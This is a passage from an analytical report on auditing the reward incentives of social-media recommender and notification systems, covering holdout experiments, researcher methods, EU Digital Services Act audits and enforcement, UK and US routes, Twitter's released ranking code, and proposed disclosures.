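Companies can withhold notifications at random in two ways, and the results can differ. They can drop individual messages, as Meta's engineers did with Instagram digests, or withhold all messages from a random group of people for several weeks.

In an invented example, a user who gets no notifications visits on 50% of days. After months of receiving them, the user has learned to wait for them, and visits on 54% of days with a notification and 40% of days without one. Dropping an occasional notification makes notifications appear to add 14 percentage points. Withholding them until the habit fades reveals the true gain of 4 points. The 10-point difference comes from notifications replacing visits the user would have made anyway.

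Withholding notifications for a long time reduces visits and means some people miss messages they wanted, so the test should exempt security alerts and direct messages. The test can also miss an effect if the same news reaches people by email.

A holdout has to run longer than the training horizon to detect harms that the policy could not learn about. Facebook's scheduler has an effective horizon of at most ten days, so a two-week holdout would add little. The early pace reported at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop was roughly half of the remaining long-term effect each month. If that pace continued, a three-month holdout would capture 88% of the effect and a six-month holdout would capture 98%.

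An experiment needs enough people as well as enough time. If 40% of users are active on a given day, an experiment using one day of data needs about 150,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a point takes nearly four million per group. Averaging over many days reduces the number of people needed.

The company also has to keep an older system running for the holdout group. If that system has the same incentive as the new one, the comparison won't reveal it. Analysts must count everyone they originally assigned, including those who quit.

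### What outsiders can do without cooperation

Researchers can create *test accounts*, which follow a script while software records what the platform sends or shows. They can also collect *data donations*, which are records that real users share about themselves, such as viewing histories or notification logs.

Test accounts can catch a company making false statements. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of its recommendations to some accounts, even though those accounts had never commented on anything. But small choices in the test design, such as how long each session lasts, can change the conclusions. The explanations had also disappeared from TikTok by the time the paper was written.

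Both methods work best with a precise question. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, recommend turning a broad risk into a hypothesis that specifies who is affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider effect. To test for the incentive found at Douyin, for example, researchers could use donated logs to check whether regular users of an app get more notifications after 10 p.m. on days when they haven't opened it. However, the people who donate their logs may not be typical users.

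Neither method is likely to reveal the reward, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an inactive test account gets three notifications every day. In the two-state example, a policy with a gamma of 0.9 and a total penalty of 0.15 for the three would send them. A policy with a gamma of 0.25 and a total penalty of 0.015 would also send them, although its horizon is little more than a day. A fixed rule to send every inactive user three notifications a day would look the same. Outsiders also see only the messages the system sent, not the ones it held back.

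But they can run experiments on settings that users control. Researchers could pay a random half of their volunteers to turn off notifications, or to switch to the non-profiled feed that the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to offer. This would measure the effect of the whole notification system or feed, not of one policy within it. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram seemingly don't keep the non-profiled feed selected, so volunteers might have to select it repeatedly.

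### Legal routes in the European Union

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services that about 10% of the EU's population use each month. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Meta, Google, LinkedIn and X among the companies covered. The only Chinese companies it lists are AliExpress, TikTok, Temu and Shein, so the rules don't appear to apply to Douyin or Kuaishou, two of the best-documented cases.

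| Provision | What it requires | Limit for an audit of incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | The platform publishes the main parameters of its recommenders | A list of parameters need not reveal a reward or a horizon |
| Articles 34 and 35 | The platform assesses and reduces systemic risks, including those from its algorithms | The platform does the assessing |
| Article 37 | An independent auditor checks compliance every year | The public version can omit confidential material |
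| Article 40 | The platform gives data to regulators and researchers, and explains its algorithms to regulators | The law doesn't define "data" |

It is unclear whether Article 27 covers notifications, because the law defines a recommender as a system that suggests information in a platform's "online interface", and a push message appears on the phone's lock screen. Articles 34 and 35 don't have this problem because they cover the design of the whole service.

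Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that platforms exploit the missing definition by offering only aggregated, predefined datasets. A company that reads the article this narrowly could refuse to hand over a reward formula or a trained model.

Researchers have also struggled to get access to public data. The European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta gave researchers inadequate access (EU Reporter, 2025). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researcher access, and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

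The European Commission's cases on addictive design concern outcomes that an audit of incentives would also examine. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it faulted TikTok for disregarding how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. At Kuaishou, engineers reward their policy when people open the company's app more often.

In the July case against Meta, the European Commission asked the company to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Checking this change properly requires knowing the reward before and after it. Officials relied partly on Meta's internal data and documents, so they may already have some of this information, but their public summary doesn't include the reward terms or horizon. *Press-Release Governance*, a 2026 commentary in Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis of the Commission's finding contestable.

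In November the Commission turned to TikTok's feed. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) expects consequences for other very large platforms with similar feeds. On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) addressed advertising. Officials found that scam advertisements had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, which stayed largely unchanged through its first four annual assessments. An ad reward like Pinterest's counts a scammer's bid the same way as an honest advertiser's.

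All these findings on design, feeds and scams are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. A final decision can bring a fine and an order to change the service. A company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) report that the Commission fined X €120 million and accepted binding commitments from TikTok.

### What the published audits examined

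An appointed auditor has the legal power to investigate much more than an outsider can. Holznagel points out that platforms must give auditors all relevant data, including data on algorithms, and that auditors must test algorithms when they have reasonable doubts about compliance. Auditors could therefore ask for everything needed to run the tests on logs and models.

The first audits, published in late 2024, did little of this. In EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), the accountants declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn. EY's staff inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender to check that its main parameters matched the published ones. They might well have learned from the same files what YouTube trains the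 recommender to increase.

Retraining came up only indirectly, when KPMG wrote that it couldn't get enough evidence to assess all the changes to TikTok's recommenders. Solarova and colleagues attribute this to continuous retraining, but the KPMG passage they quote mentions only changes. The other recommender checks that they and Holznagel quote concern user controls and published parameters, not rewards or horizons.

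EY and KPMG also skipped the risk-assessment duties for Facebook and TikTok, on the grounds that the Commission was already investigating them. FTI Consulting audited the same duties at X despite an open investigation, and reported seeing no evidence of robust risk assessments. X has since replaced FTI, as the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) notes. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, so there is a real risk that they will punish critical ones, but the replacement doesn't prove that X did so.

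Auditors who admit that their evidence is weak also seem to give worse verdicts. Solarova and colleagues observe that KPMG reached negative conclusions about TikTok where KPMG admitted the limits of its checks, while EY reached positive conclusions about YouTube for claims that EY backed with no statistics. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined audits of 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* reports that auditors and platforms defined key terms inconsistently.

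The 2026 reports are still coming out. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library that lets an AI assistant search the reports. Anyone can look for "reward", "discount factor", "long-term value" or "retrain". The search matches exact words and can miss text in tables and scanned pages, so an empty result doesn't prove that a report omits the subject.

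### Britain and the United States

Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can require platforms to provide information and demonstrate how their algorithms work. Researchers have fewer ways to get such information. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) notes that Twitter withdrew free research access to its data in 2023 and that Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

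The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions about their practices, but the US appears to have no federal equivalent of the EU's annual audit. Lawsuits can also force changes. In August 2026, Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers. These limits and restrictions would count as overrides on the extraction form.

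### Released ranking code

Code can reveal details that a paper leaves vague. In March 2023, Twitter published much of its recommendation code, including the weights its ranking model gave to predicted reactions. A predicted reply had a weight of 13.5 and a predicted like 0.5, which shows a clear incentive to show posts that provoke replies. Twitter's engineers also wrote that they adjusted the weights periodically to improve platform metrics, which is direct evidence of an outer loop.

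The release left out the training data and the trained models, so outsiders couldn't probe how the system treated a given user. It also left out the results of the A/B tests behind the weights. When X first released code for its newer feed, in January 2026, it published the scoring formula without the values of the weights. Outsiders also can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes. An auditor with access could check by running logged requests through the public code and comparing the scores.

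### Six disclosures that would settle most open findings

| Disclosure | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Every reward term, with its unit, weight and scale | What Facebook's two metrics count, and whether watch time outweighs return time at Kuaishou |
| Step length, discount factor and end of an episode | Whether Facebook's scheduler keeps notifying inactive users, and how far ahead LinkedIn's systems plan |
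| Every limit outside the reward, including caps per person and rules for night hours | Whether anything guards against Douyin's late messages or late viewing on YouTube |
| The metrics and test lengths that staff use to choose between policies | Whether selection favours slower effects than training does |
| Predicted and actual outcomes for whatever the policy chose | Whether Pinterest's policy exploits overestimated ads |
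| Results of the longest holdout, grouped by users' activity before it began, with session lengths, night use and opt-outs | Whether Kuaishou's policy splits visits, and whether Facebook's made inactive users active |

The first four would fit on a few pages, and engineers already know the answers. A Reward Report, the format Gilbert and colleagues proposed, could include them. The other two require data analysis, but companies often already have the data.

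Pinterest has published reward weights, Kuaishou its discount factor between sessions, and Meta the discount factor of its bidding system, which weakens the objection that these details are trade secrets. If a value is sensitive, a company could publish a range, such as a horizon of 5 to 20 days, and give the exact figure to its auditor and the regulator. Holznagel notes that the right to redact the public report doesn't justify leaving anything out of the audit.

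Gaming is a more serious worry for some entries. Once people know that a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, they can write posts to provoke replies. Advertisers could exploit the exact rule for a reserve price. Companies could reasonably show these details only to auditors. But someone who receives notifications can't exploit a discount factor or a nightly limit, so the risk of gaming is no reason to hide those.

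Weights change quickly, especially where AI agents retune them, as at Kuaishou and Shopee, so any disclosure can soon be out of date. Companies could publish the range within which staff or software may move each weight, and keep a dated log of changes for auditors, which KPMG could have used at TikTok.
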